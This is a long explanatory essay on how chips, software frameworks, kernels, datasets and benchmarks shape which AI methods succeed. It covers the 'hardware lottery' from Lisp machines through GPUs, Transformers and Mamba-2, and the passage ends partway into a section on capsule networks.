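# How shared software and hardware shape AI research, and whether they can steer safety practice

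## What research infrastructure is and how it can influence research

Research infrastructure in artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the chips, software, datasets, benchmarks and computing services that many researchers share but few control. A researcher developing a new kind of model usually gets the chips, the software that drives them and the billions of words of training text from companies and open-source projects, so the model has to work with what they supply.

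In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. If common tools affect which methods researchers pursue, the people who maintain those tools may be able to spread safety practices, which are things developers do to find or reduce harm from AI systems, such as testing, documenting or securing a model. How far that could work depends on how tools affect research and whether anyone can detect the effect.

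### What makes something infrastructure

Railways, water mains and power lines are familiar examples of infrastructure. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) uses such examples to argue that infrastructure is a relation between a thing and the people who work with it. The water supply is infrastructure to a cook making dinner, but to a plumber it is the thing being worked on. The same is true of a program that multiplies matrices on a chip. One engineer spends months tuning it, while thousands of students call it with a single line of code and never look at how it works.

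Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure, several of which fit AI closely. Infrastructure reaches beyond any single site or event, so many people share it. It is built on an "installed base" of older things and inherits their limits. For example, optical fibres follow old railway lines, and computer keyboards keep the layout typists had already learned. Newcomers learn to use infrastructure as part of joining a community. People mostly notice it when it breaks, as in a power cut.

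A good tool does not necessarily become infrastructure. Star and Ruhleder spent three years studying the Worm Community System, a digital library and publishing system for about 1,400 biologists who studied a nematode. Most of the people they interviewed liked the system, but most had not signed on, and many went to the then-new World Wide Web instead.

### The layers beneath one experiment

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) observes that software engineers often split a problem into the algorithm, the software that computes it and the hardware that runs the software. An AI experiment also needs data and a way to measure results, and it usually needs computers that someone else owns.

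A cheap, well-documented training run from January 2026 involves every layer. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) reported spending about $73 to train a language model that outscored GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. He estimated that training GPT-2 originally cost $43,000. A language model is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers. Training feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts each next word fragment, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this thousands of times.

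Karpathy rented the machine from a computing service. It had eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $24 an hour, and he needed it for three hours.

The H100 is an accelerator, a chip built to do many simple calculations at once. The main accelerators used in AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others make, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An ordinary processor, or CPU, can follow any complicated list of instructions but handles them largely one after another. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which accelerators do far faster than CPUs because each one splits into many small, independent calculations.

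A chip spends time fetching numbers from memory as well as doing arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for the A100, the H100's predecessor. The A100's main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. A much smaller store on the chip holds about 20 megabytes and delivers roughly 19 terabytes a second. A program that keeps its numbers in the small store can run several times faster than one that does not.

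A model's speed depends partly on its kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operators on a particular chip. Operators are the basic calculations from which programmers assemble a model, such as a matrix multiplication or a sort. *FlashAttention* describes a kernel for attention, the central calculation in the Transformer design used by most language models. Attention scores every item in a text against every other, so a text of N items produces a table of N × N scores. The standard implementation writes this table to main memory and reads it back. Dao and colleagues instead processed the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory and never wrote out the whole table. In one GPT-2 test, their kernel did more arithmetic than the standard one (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion) but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3. It produced the same mathematical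 result in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. They wrote it in CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, because the usual tools gave them too little control over memory.

Karpathy's run uses a later version of this kernel, but he did not have to write any kernels himself because he wrote his model in PyTorch. PyTorch is a framework, a software library in which researchers write and train models. *ConFL* (2023) describes the typical arrangement, in which programmers write in a language such as Python and the framework turns their code into a graph of operators, picks a kernel for each and sends the work to whatever chip is present. Training also needs a gradient for each number in the model, which measures how the error would change if that number changed a little and so shows which way to shift it. Researchers once derived the formulas for gradients by hand for each new design. Frameworks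 now compute gradients through automatic differentiation, provided the model consists of operators whose derivatives the framework already contains.

The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational web pages hosted by the company Hugging Face. The score came from a benchmark, which is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule that people use to compare methods. Karpathy used CORE, which combines 22 smaller benchmarks into one number. A run succeeds if it scores higher than GPT-2, which gets 0.256525.

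All this is easy to overlook while it works. NVIDIA's guide to the same training run lists some of the layers as requirements: the company's own packaged copy of PyTorch, an access token for Hugging Face, and network connections to the hosted datasets. If any of these is missing, the experiment stops, regardless of the merits of the idea being tested.

### Five forms of influence

Infrastructure can make an idea possible on the machines researchers have. Path-X is a test in which a model reads an image as a string of about 16,000 pixels and decides whether a path joins two points. No Transformer had done better than chance, which is 50%, until one using the FlashAttention kernel scored 61.4%. The kernel's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the input rather than to its square, and Dao and colleagues credit the result solely to the longer input this allowed.

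More often, tools change how much computing time an idea takes relative to its rivals. A chip that ran every idea twice as fast would leave that ratio unchanged. Researchers have proposed many variants of attention, such as ones that confine each word to its own document or penalise distant words, but hand-tuned kernels cover only a handful. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Attention*, built a tool that turns a few lines of PyTorch into a fast kernel for most variants. For variants that the existing fast kernels did not cover, it ran 5.5 to 8 times faster than PyTorch's general-purpose fallback. The mathematics was the same in both cases, so the slowness came from the missing kernel. Dong and colleagues call this a "software lottery". Their tool narrowed the gap, but *Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels* (2026) finds that FlexAttention and similar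 tools still make wasteful trips to memory when they handle variants that adjust scores by the distance between words.

A third kind of influence is the choice of what to measure. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants race to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed level of error on eight H100s. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI research system cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 by refining kernels. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) sets a task with the same target error but counts training steps instead of seconds. Faster kernels don't improve that score because they don't reduce the number of steps, but a method that learns more per step does, even if every step takes longer.

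A default is what a tool does when the user makes no choice. Defaults can influence research even when switching is easy, because many users will never consider it. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Karpathy's code trains on text from FineWeb-Edu unless the user chooses otherwise. The choice of dataset can matter a good deal. When contributors to the project replaced the default one in March 2026, the time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

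Finally, infrastructure affects who can do the research. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) describes physicists who want to work with AI but lack the machines. Much of this work needs only a good laptop, though even that can strain a junior researcher's budget. Larger experiments need clusters or cloud services that a group may not be able to afford. AI research also needs experiments that aren't guaranteed to produce a physics result, and arrangements that suit traditional computational science leave little room for them.

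These forms can compound. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that tools, training data, benchmarks and skills reinforce one another. For example, a method with a fast kernel attracts users, their results make it the standard point of comparison, and engineers then have more reason to speed it up further. If this goes far enough, it leads to lock-in, where users keep a tool because switching is too difficult or expensive.

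### Telling influence from correlation

Successful ideas that suit the tools of their day are easy to find. Showing that the tools influenced an idea's success also requires showing that the idea would have fared differently with other tools, even if its merits and the people working on it had stayed the same.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 5,357 papers from leading conferences on language processing, of which 111 won awards. Ten times as many GPUs was associated with 1.7 times the odds of an award (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.4). For a paper with an average chance of about 2%, that would mean roughly 3.5%. Newer chips showed no clear association. The extra GPUs may have led to better papers, but well-equipped laboratories may also hire stronger researchers, or a promising early result may have helped its authors get more GPUs. The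 correlation therefore doesn't establish that GPUs improved the papers, and the study treats it only as an association.

One step in the causal chain, from tools to training time, can be tested directly. The seventh record in the NanoGPT speedrun came purely from a newer version of PyTorch, which cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. Zhao and colleagues later reran the early records on their own machines, using the newer version for all of them, and the difference between the sixth and seventh records disappeared. This is about as clean a demonstration as the subject allows, though the effect was only about one minute of training time.

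How cost affects whether an idea succeeds is much harder to observe. Nobody can rerun a decade of research with different chips, and Hooker grants that the counterfactual is hard to model. Comparisons across time help little because many factors change together. Karpathy credits the fall in cost from $43,000 to $73 to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. It is also hard to tell whether an abandoned idea was bad or its supporters ran out of attempts. Karpathy says that ruling out an idea is very difficult, perhaps impossible, and that some ideas need several attempts.

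### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how much the number of attempts could matter. The figures are invented, except that the slowdown matches the top of the range that Dong and colleagues measured. Suppose two ideas are equally good, and each training run has a 2% chance of giving a result that convinces other researchers. The budget pays for 100 runs of the first idea. The second runs eight times slower, so the same budget pays for only 12 complete runs. The chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that every run fails:

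- fast idea: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%
- slow idea: 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

If each idea gets such a budget, the fast idea succeeds and the slow one fails about 68% of the time. The reverse happens about 3% of the time. Someone who saw only the published results would usually wrongly conclude that the fast idea was better. To succeed as often as the fast idea, the slow idea would need a 15.5% chance of success on each run, nearly eight times the fast idea's chance.

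The calculation assumes equal merit, independent runs and a fixed budget, and real research departs from all three. Ideas differ in quality, and sometimes the fast one is better. Runs that share a hidden bug fail together, so extra runs add less than the formula implies. Researchers who learn from each failure gain more from extra runs, which can widen the gap between the fast idea and the slow one. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that someone will write a faster kernel for the slow idea, as Dong and colleagues in effect did for many variants of attention.

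The size of the budget affects the chances of success most. Ten times the money pays for 1,000 runs on a well-supported idea or 125 on a badly supported one, which gives chances of almost 100% and 92%, so the handicap nearly disappears. A tenth of the original budget pays for 10 runs or one, and the chances are 18% and 2%. On these assumptions, mostly only rich laboratories can afford to find out whether a badly supported idea works.

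## How the available chips affected which methods succeeded

Hooker defines a hardware lottery as a case where an idea wins because of the available hardware and software, not because it is superior to its rivals. Hooker never defines "superior", and which historical cases count as hardware lotteries depends on the definition.

### What "superior" could mean

If a method needs N operations to reach some result, such as a given accuracy at recognising photographs, and the available machines perform r of those operations per dollar, the result costs N/r dollars. A method can be cheap because it needs few operations or because machines happen to do its kind of operation cheaply. Suppose method A needs 10²⁰ operations and machines do 10¹⁷ of them per dollar, so it costs $1,000. If method B needs a fifth as many operations, but machines do only 10¹⁶ of that kind per dollar, it costs $2,000.

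If "superior" means better on today's machines, method A is superior. Under that definition hardware lotteries hardly exist, because any advantage a method gets from the hardware counts as merit.

"Better" could instead mean better on ideal machines, where each method runs on hardware that engineers have put similar effort into developing for it. If a chip built for B could reach 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, B would cost $200, and A's success would be an example of the hardware lottery. But such a chip may not be possible, because fetching numbers scattered around memory generally takes more time and energy than reading them in order. Part of the difference in r may therefore come from the method itself rather than from the history of the chip industry.

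A third standard is results per unit of cost, which guides how research budgets are spent. But GPUs were cheap in 2012 partly because millions of people had bought them to play games, so a comparison at 2012 prices partly reflects the demand for games.

Hooker asks which methods that fail today would look successful on other hardware. That question only makes sense if we judge each method by how it would perform on the hardware best suited to it. This is also the hardest standard to apply, because nobody has built most of that hardware.

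### Symbolic AI and Lisp machines

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic. Researchers wrote knowledge as facts and if-then rules, and programs reasoned by combining them. The programming languages Lisp and Prolog made this easy. Lisp stores both programs and data as lists of symbols. In Prolog, the programmer states facts and rules, and the system searches for a proof. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting numbers, were awkward to write in either. Hooker notes that neural networks had no obvious language until MATLAB arrived in 1992, and that most people working on them used low-level languages such as C++. She concludes that the long popularity of symbolic AI is hard to separate from how well it fitted the tools.

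Lisp machines, computers built to run the programming language Lisp, came too late to explain how symbolic AI became the mainstream. John McCarthy designed Lisp for symbolic AI in the late 1950s, and symbolic AI had been the mainstream for about two decades when Symbolics launched its first product in 1981. A Lisp variable can hold a whole number, a fraction or a list, and an ordinary processor needs extra instructions to find out which before it can add two values. Moon (1987) explained how Symbolics computers did this check in hardware during the addition, so that it took no extra time. *The Lisp Machine*, a history of these computers, describes a "brief but heady vogue" in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Xerox and Texas Instruments also entered the market.

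Specialist AI computers may have discouraged researchers from trying other methods, such as neural networks. Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues compared the speeds of neural networks on a dozen computers in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*. They measured speed in connections per second, where a connection is one use of a weight (an adjustable number in the network). The Symbolics 3600, a specialist AI computer, processed 35,000 connections per second, while the Sun 3, an ordinary workstation, processed 250,000.

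According to the Computer History Wiki, mass-produced microprocessors soon became so fast that the special circuits in Lisp machines, which were made in small numbers, no longer gave them an advantage, and the Lisp machine maker Symbolics went bankrupt in 1996. Neural networks did not take over AI research until well over a decade later.

### The Connection Machine and its contemporaries

In the 1980s, several groups built parallel computers, which use many processors at once. Hooker wrote in an essay that most of them, including the Connection Machine and the Ring Array Processor, were geared towards logic programming in Prolog and Lisp and were poorly suited to neural networks. She left this sentence out of a later version, and documents from the time mostly contradict it.

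*The Connection Machine* (Hillis, 1981) addressed the von Neumann bottleneck. A conventional computer keeps its data in memory, separate from the processor. Only a few memory locations are in use at any moment, so most of the silicon sits idle, and adding memory increases the idle share. Hillis proposed giving every small piece of memory its own simple processor, perhaps a million in all. He wanted the machine to search semantic networks, which are graphs with concepts as nodes and relations as links. Given "Clyde is an elephant" and "elephants are grey", it should quickly infer that Clyde is grey, even with millions of facts stored.

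So Hooker is right that the Connection Machine's designers had symbolic AI in mind, but they weren't thinking of logic programming. A survey by Refenes groups the Connection Machine with the Boltzmann machine, a kind of neural network, and puts Lisp and Prolog in a different group.

The physicist Richard Feynman worked at Hillis's company in the summer of 1983, before the Connection Machine existed. Hillis recalls in *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine* that Feynman invited John Hopfield to speak there about his neural networks, then worked out how to run them on the machine. Each processor would simulate one artificial neuron and store the strengths of its connections in memory. Hillis says the method worked "particularly well" on the design because every processor could be busy all the time. He expected it to run hundreds of times faster than on any conventional computer, but that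 was an estimate made before the machine ran its first program in April 1985.

Charles Rosenberg and Guy Blelloch described the first test of back-propagation on the Connection Machine in *Network learning on the connection machine* (1987). Back-propagation, the standard way to compute the gradients used in training, works backwards through the network from the error at the output. Their network learned to pronounce English text, and it ran nearly twice as fast as on a Cray-2, one of the leading supercomputers of the day. Messages between processors slowed it down more than the arithmetic did.

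Zhang and colleagues at Hillis's company reduced that problem on the next model, the CM-2. Each processor held one column of the network, multiplied its numbers, added the results to a running total and passed a value to its neighbour. Communication then took only about a third of the time. They reported 180 million connections per second, against 50 million for a Cray X-MP, but the CM-2 figure covers only the forward pass, in which a network computes its output. In training, the CM-2 updated 40 million weights per second, so it may have had little or no lead over the Cray.

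Other parallel machines did better. Witbrock and Zagha (1989) trained the same kind of network on IBM's experimental GF11 at 900 million connections per second, including forward and backward passes, which was more than 20 times the CM-2's training rate. Only 356 of the GF11's 566 processors were working. Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues describe the Ring Array Processor and a software package written specially for neural networks. A desktop version of the machine performed 100 million arithmetic operations per second, compared with 2 million on a workstation of the time.

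Neural networks therefore had suitable hardware by 1989, but very few people could use it. Hooker's other explanation holds up better here. The machines were expensive to develop, lacked shared software, and had no consumer market to fund the next generation. Hillis's company relied on American defence research money and went bankrupt after that funding ran out.

### Why ordinary processors were slow

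Most researchers had a computer with a single CPU, and the bottleneck Hillis described affected neural networks too. To run one example through a network, the processor fetches each weight from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. A weight usually takes up four bytes, so memory that delivers a billion bytes per second supplies at most 250 million weights per second, however fast the processor does arithmetic.

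Programmers can avoid much of this by processing many examples together. With 100 examples, each weight fetched is used in 100 multiplications. The calculation becomes a multiplication of two matrices, and if both are n × n, each number is used in n multiplications. A program that works in blocks, as FlashAttention does on GPUs, can use each number many times per fetch.

Large matrix multiplications reuse data more than most calculations do, so Hooker overstates the bottleneck when she says it made conventional computers "terribly ill-suited" to matrix multiplication. A more lasting problem than the bottleneck was that a CPU has few arithmetic units, since much of the chip goes to fast memory and to circuits for coping with unpredictable programs. Hooker also says that training networks with several layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible", but Google trained a nine-layer network on CPUs in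 2012, using 1,000 machines.

### Graphics chips and the results of 2012

Graphics chips have many simple arithmetic units because a video game repeats the same short calculation for millions of pixels. These units also suit matrix multiplication. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung reported that a graphics card made a neural network for finding text in images about 20 times faster. Two years later, Kumar Chellapilla and two colleagues at Microsoft made networks that read documents about three to four times faster. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported speed-ups of up to 70 times for large networks, which cut one training run from several weeks to about a day.

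These numbers depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned the CPU program they compared against. In 2010, Intel engineers carefully tuned both the CPU and GPU programs for 14 kinds of calculation and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average. Intel sells CPUs, so it had an interest in this result.

Hooker compares two experiments in which networks learned to pick out cats and faces from unlabelled YouTube images. Google's 2012 experiment used 16,000 CPU cores. She says that a year later another group solved the same task with "only two CPU cores and four GPUs". But *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reports that the replication used three servers, each with four GPUs and two quad-core CPUs, for a total of 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores. Hooker seems to have described only one server and counted its two quad-core CPUs as two cores.

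Even the corrected comparison is lopsided, because a "core" means different things on the two kinds of chip. Each of those GPUs had 1,536 small arithmetic units, so twelve of them together had more than 18,000. Cost is a better measure. The Register (2013), citing *Wired*, put Google's equipment at about $1 million and the GPU system at about $20,000. That fiftyfold saving is still large, and it put experiments of this size within reach of a university group.

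Google's choice of CPUs was also reasonable. A GPU of the time could hold about 250 million weights. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying that many to another machine over an ordinary network took at least eight seconds, while computing the gradients for an image took milliseconds. Google's engineers found that their CPU cluster could train a medium-sized speech model in under a tenth of the time a single GPU needed. Coates's group had to buy faster networking and write their own software to use several GPU servers together effectively.

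The Stanford group also changed the neural network to suit the chip. In Google's design, each artificial neuron took input from its own small patch of the image, which produced a matrix of mostly zeros. The group's first program for this ran at 300 billion operations per second on GPUs capable of over a trillion. They then arranged the neurons in blocks that shared the same patch, which turned the work into smaller multiplications without the zeros. This raised the speed to between 702 and 885 billion operations per second. The network could still find faces, but nobody had shown that blocks were better for processing images, only that they were faster to compute.

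AlexNet, a different kind of network, won over the field in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on two gaming GPUs in five to six days and entered it in a contest to name the objects in photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Its error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%.

The speeds from the 1980s allow a rough estimate of how long AlexNet would have taken on earlier machines. The network uses about 0.7 billion connections per image, and training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, for a total of about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ connections.

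| Machine | Connections per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3600 (Lisp machine) | 35,000 | about 70,000 years |
| Sun 3 (workstation) | 250,000 | about 10,000 years |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 40 million | about 60 years |
| IBM GF11 | 900 million | about 2.7 years |
| Two gaming GPUs, 2012 | about 160 billion | 5 to 6 days |

The estimate ignores memory limits and assumes that speeds measured on small networks would carry over to a large one. The figures for the Symbolics and the Sun may also leave out the backward pass, in which case they overstate those machines' speed. Still, the gaps are so wide that an error of a factor of two or three hardly matters. A workstation would have needed thousands of years to produce this result, and even the best experimental supercomputer would have needed years for a single attempt.

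By the ideal-machine standard, then, neural networks look like an idea that poor hardware held back. The GPU is also the clearest case in this history, because designers made early graphics chips good at parallel arithmetic for games. Neural networks had no part in that, so the influence can only have run from the chip to the method.

### Why the Transformer suits GPUs

Many kinds of neural network run well on GPUs, and the Transformer, which Google researchers invented in 2017, runs especially well. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, sets out the calculation. Take a text of n word fragments, each represented by a list of d numbers, so that the whole text is an n × d matrix called H. One layer of the model does the following:

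1. It multiplies H by three matrices of learned weights to get three new matrices, Q, K and V.
2. It multiplies Q by K turned on its side. The result is attention's n × n table of scores.
3. It rescales each row of the table so that the scores add up to one, and multiplies the table by V. Each fragment's new list is now a weighted mixture of information from all the others.
4. It passes the mixture through further weight matrices, which treat every fragment in the same way.

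Everything here except the rescaling consists mainly of multiplying large, regular matrices. When n and d are both 1,000, a typical layer performs about 14 billion multiplications in matrix products and only millions of other operations.

The Transformer's other advantage is in training. The training text is known in advance, so a Transformer can make all the predictions for a 1,000-fragment text in one pass, provided that a mask hides later fragments from each position. Recurrent networks, which dominated language processing before, process a text in order and keep a running summary. Each summary depends on the one before it, so the chip has to take 1,000 steps in sequence. Processing many texts in parallel uses more of the chip but doesn't reduce the number of steps. The Transformer loses this advantage when a trained model generates new text, because it can't process a fragment that it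 hasn't yet produced.

The new design's fit with the available chips was at least partly deliberate. Its inventors knew which chips they had and picked a calculation that would use them well. Joshi notes that Google had found recurrent networks inefficient to train on its very large translation datasets, and that this was one motivation for the design.

Joshi nonetheless calls the Transformer a winner of the hardware lottery. He compares it with graph neural networks, in which each item exchanges information only with its neighbours. Mathematically, a Transformer is a graph network in which every item neighbours every other. For 1,000 items with ten neighbours each, the graph network processes 10,000 pairs and the Transformer a million. Yet Joshi reports that graph networks are orders of magnitude slower to train on current hardware, except when the graphs are very sparse or extremely large.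 Graph networks are slower because they have to look up each item's neighbours and collect numbers from scattered places in memory.

This resembles methods A and B in the invented example, but it doesn't show that graph networks would outperform Transformers on better hardware. Joshi also gives reasons for the Transformer's success that are unrelated to speed. The Transformer doesn't need a graph in advance, it can relate distant items directly, and with enough training it can learn that nearby items matter more.

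### Rivals redesigned for matrix multiplication

The n × n table makes Transformers expensive for long texts, since doubling the length quadruples the table. One family of rivals, called state-space models, avoids it by keeping a summary of fixed size, as recurrent networks do. In simplified form, the model updates its summary h at each position t and then reads an output y from it:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ  and  yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

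Here x is the input, a controls how quickly old information fades, B controls what goes into the summary, and C controls what comes out. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba (2023) was the best-known model of this kind. Its update rule could run in parallel through a technique called a scan, but a scan doesn't use a GPU's matrix-multiplication circuits. On Nvidia's A100, those circuits do about 312 trillion operations per second and the rest of the chip does about 19 trillion, so the scan was limited to the slower rate.

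For Mamba-2, in 2024, Dao and Gu simplified the rule. Mamba had allowed different parts of the summary to fade at different rates. In Mamba-2, a is a single number for a whole group of them. Writing out the updates then gives:

yᵢ = Σ (Cᵢ · Bⱼ)(aⱼ₊₁ × … × aᵢ) xⱼ, summed over all positions j up to i

The products Cᵢ · Bⱼ form a table of scores between positions, much like the Transformer's but with a fading factor instead of rescaling. Computing the whole table would require the heavy computation that the design was meant to avoid. Mamba-2 therefore cuts the text into blocks, uses matrix multiplication within each block and passes only the summary from one block to the next. Its core calculation ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's, which also made a much larger summary practical.

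Dao and Gu gave up some mathematical flexibility to get this speed. The larger summary may well have more than made up for that loss, and Mamba-2 was competitive with Transformers of similar size. But they chose that particular restriction because the chip was better at matrix products than at scans. On a processor equally good at both, they would have had much less reason to choose it.

Models that combine the two approaches have since entered ordinary use. IBM's Granite 4.0, released in October 2025, includes models with nine Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next used three layers of a related fixed-summary design for each attention layer, and the company kept that pattern in Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. Designers keep some attention layers because a fixed-size summary can lose details that the model later needs word for word. Large models with no attention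 layers remain rare.

The Chinese company MiniMax built a large hybrid model but returned to full attention for its M2 model in late 2025. Its engineers said that attention methods that use less compute had done worse on complicated reasoning at large scale, and that the software supporting them was less mature. Even the people who ran the experiments could not fully separate the merit of the methods from the maturity of their software.

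### Other explanations for the same history

By 2012, researchers had more data and new methods as well as better chips. ImageNet supplied over a million labelled photographs, which nobody had in 1989. AlexNet used a simpler formula for its artificial neurons, which made a smaller test network learn about six times faster. It also used dropout, which switches off neurons at random to stop a network from memorising its training examples.

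The experiment by Coates and colleagues suggests that computing power alone could do little. With 16 servers, they trained a network of 11 billion weights, about six times the size of their replication of Google's network. The larger network's best cat detector was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the smaller network's and 64.7% for guessing. They concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms. GPUs had made learning from unlabelled data far cheaper, but the approach that spread was AlexNet's, which learned from labelled photographs.

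This fits Hooker's argument that breakthroughs need several conditions to hold at once and can fail if one is missing. If data, techniques and chips were all necessary, there is no good way to say what share of the credit belongs to chips. Still, neural networks couldn't have succeeded in this way much earlier on the machines most researchers had. Cheap chips probably also helped people find the missing techniques, because finding them took many trial runs.

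A more fundamental objection comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in his 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" that general methods that use growing computing power keep beating methods built on human knowledge. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind apply his argument to hardware lotteries in a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects. They write that deep learning "won fair and square" if the ability to benefit from more computation is itself a merit.

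Sutton's argument is a good explanation of why learned networks overtook handwritten rules, because faster computers improve learning much more than they improve rules. It explains less about contests between two methods that both learn. A recurrent network and a Transformer can each use more computation, but the chips on sale supply the kind that one of them needs far more cheaply. The argument implies that a method that uses a lot of computation will win, but not which one. It also implies that a method's merit depends on the date, because in 1989 people couldn't afford to run the methods that needed a lot of computation.

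Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a loop in which hardware favours certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build chips even more specialised for them. Transformers therefore fit recent accelerators well partly because they had already succeeded. That can't fully explain the fit, because Google was using its first TPU, which is built around a large matrix-multiplication unit, in 2015, two years before the Transformer existed. Much of that chip's early work was running recurrent networks. Neural networks already relied on matrix multiplication, and the Transformer used it more efficiently.

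New chips are slow and expensive to develop, which gives established methods an advantage. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if it is used for more than three years, so designers target calculations that are already popular. Her example of a method that lacked hardware support is pruning, which removes unimportant weights from a trained network. Removing weights one by one leaves zeros in irregular places, and chips built for regular matrices gain almost nothing from skipping them. She expected hardware to catch up, and it partly has. Nvidia's A100 can skip zeros, but only when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, so researchers who want the extra speed have to prune in that pattern.

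## How software frameworks affect which methods are tried

Pruning individual weights brought little speedup because chips had no circuits for skipping scattered zeros. Other methods are slow even on chips that could run them well, because nobody has written an efficient program, or kernel, for them. Researchers call this a software lottery. Hooker counts it as part of the hardware lottery, but it can be much easier to fix. One skilled engineer can often write a kernel in a few months, while a new chip takes years and costs tens of millions of dollars.

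A rough calculation helps to show whether software or hardware is slowing a program down. Suppose a program performs F arithmetic operations and moves B bytes to and from main memory, on a chip that can perform P operations and move W bytes per second. The program takes at least F/P or B/W seconds, whichever is longer. In the GPT-2 test of FlashAttention, the standard program performed 66.6 billion operations, which an A100 could finish in about 0.2 milliseconds. It also moved 40.3 gigabytes, which takes at least 27 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes a second. FlashAttention moved about a ninth as much data and ran nearly six times as fast on the same chip, so most of the original delay came from the software.

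It is hard to know how little data a method really has to move. FlashAttention, which reduced the data movement needed to compute attention, appeared five years after the Transformer. A new method with few users may never get that much scrutiny, so people can wrongly conclude that the method is slow when the problem is its software.

### From hand-derived gradients to PyTorch

Before a researcher can worry about speed, the method has to train at all, which requires gradients. Until about 2010, most researchers worked out the formulas on paper and then programmed them. Take a toy model with a single weight w. It multiplies its input x by w to get z, squares z to get a prediction p, and has an error E = (p − t)², where t is the right answer. The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient as a product with one factor for each step:

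dE/dw = dE/dp × dp/dz × dz/dw = 2(p − t) × 2z × x

If w is 1, x is 3 and t is 5, then z is 3, p is 9 and the gradient is 8 × 6 × 3 = 144. The positive sign means that raising w would raise the error, so training lowers w.

A real network has many steps and millions of weights, and a change to one step alters the gradients of every weight before it. Mistakes were easy to miss because a program with a wrong gradient often still ran but learned badly. Researchers could check a gradient formula by changing one weight slightly and measuring the error again, but that took a separate run for each weight.

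With automatic differentiation, the framework stores a derivative rule for each operator, records which operators the model used, and multiplies the derivatives together, working backwards from the error. To cube z instead of squaring it, a researcher changes one line, and the framework uses the derivative 3z² instead of 2z. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the weights and usually takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards.

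Theano, which a group at the University of Montreal published in 2010, combined automatic differentiation with code for GPUs. Torch, from the same period, offered ready-made layers that came with gradient code. Users could stack these layers freely, but they generally had to write the gradient by hand for any new kind of layer. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and as in Theano, the programmer described the whole calculation as a graph before running it. This suited networks with a fixed structure but was awkward for models whose structure changed from one example to the next, such as a network that followed the grammar of each sentence. Ordinary Python loops and conditions could not depend on the data inside the graph.

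PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2017, runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it and records the steps. An earlier framework, Chainer, worked the same way. Şuhan, Libenzi and colleagues (2021) attribute the popularity of this "eager" style in *LazyTensor* to its ease of use and to programmers being able to use the whole host language. Many researchers later moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch.

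*Flashlight* (Kahn, Pratap and colleagues, 2022) points out that eager execution rules out many optimisations, because a framework that runs one operation at a time can't rearrange or merge operations it hasn't yet received. PyTorch has since added a compiler, which recovers the graph from ordinary Python code and translates it into efficient instructions for the chip. A paper on an unrelated project, also called *Flashlight* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025), cites average speed-ups from the compiler on an A100 of 2.27 times for running models and 1.41 times for training them, across more than 180 models.

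Automatic differentiation made it easy to try any design that combines existing operators, much as Lisp had made it easy to write rules. But it only guarantees that the design can be trained, and the speed of training still depends on whether someone has written good kernels for its operators.

### Capsule networks

In 2017 and 2018, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed capsule networks for recognising images. A neuron in an ordinary neural network outputs one number, which roughly indicates how strongly a feature is present. A capsule outputs a group of numbers that also describe the feature's pose, such as its position and angle. Each capsule uses its feature's pose to predict the poses of larger objects. For example, the angle of a nose implies the angle of the face. If the predictions from several parts agree, the network treats the larger object as present.

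Image networks rely on convolution, in which a small window of weights slides across the picture. At each position (x, y), the network multiplies the inputs in the window by the weights and adds up the results:

output[x, y, o] = Σ input[x + i, y + j, c] × weight[i, j, c, o]

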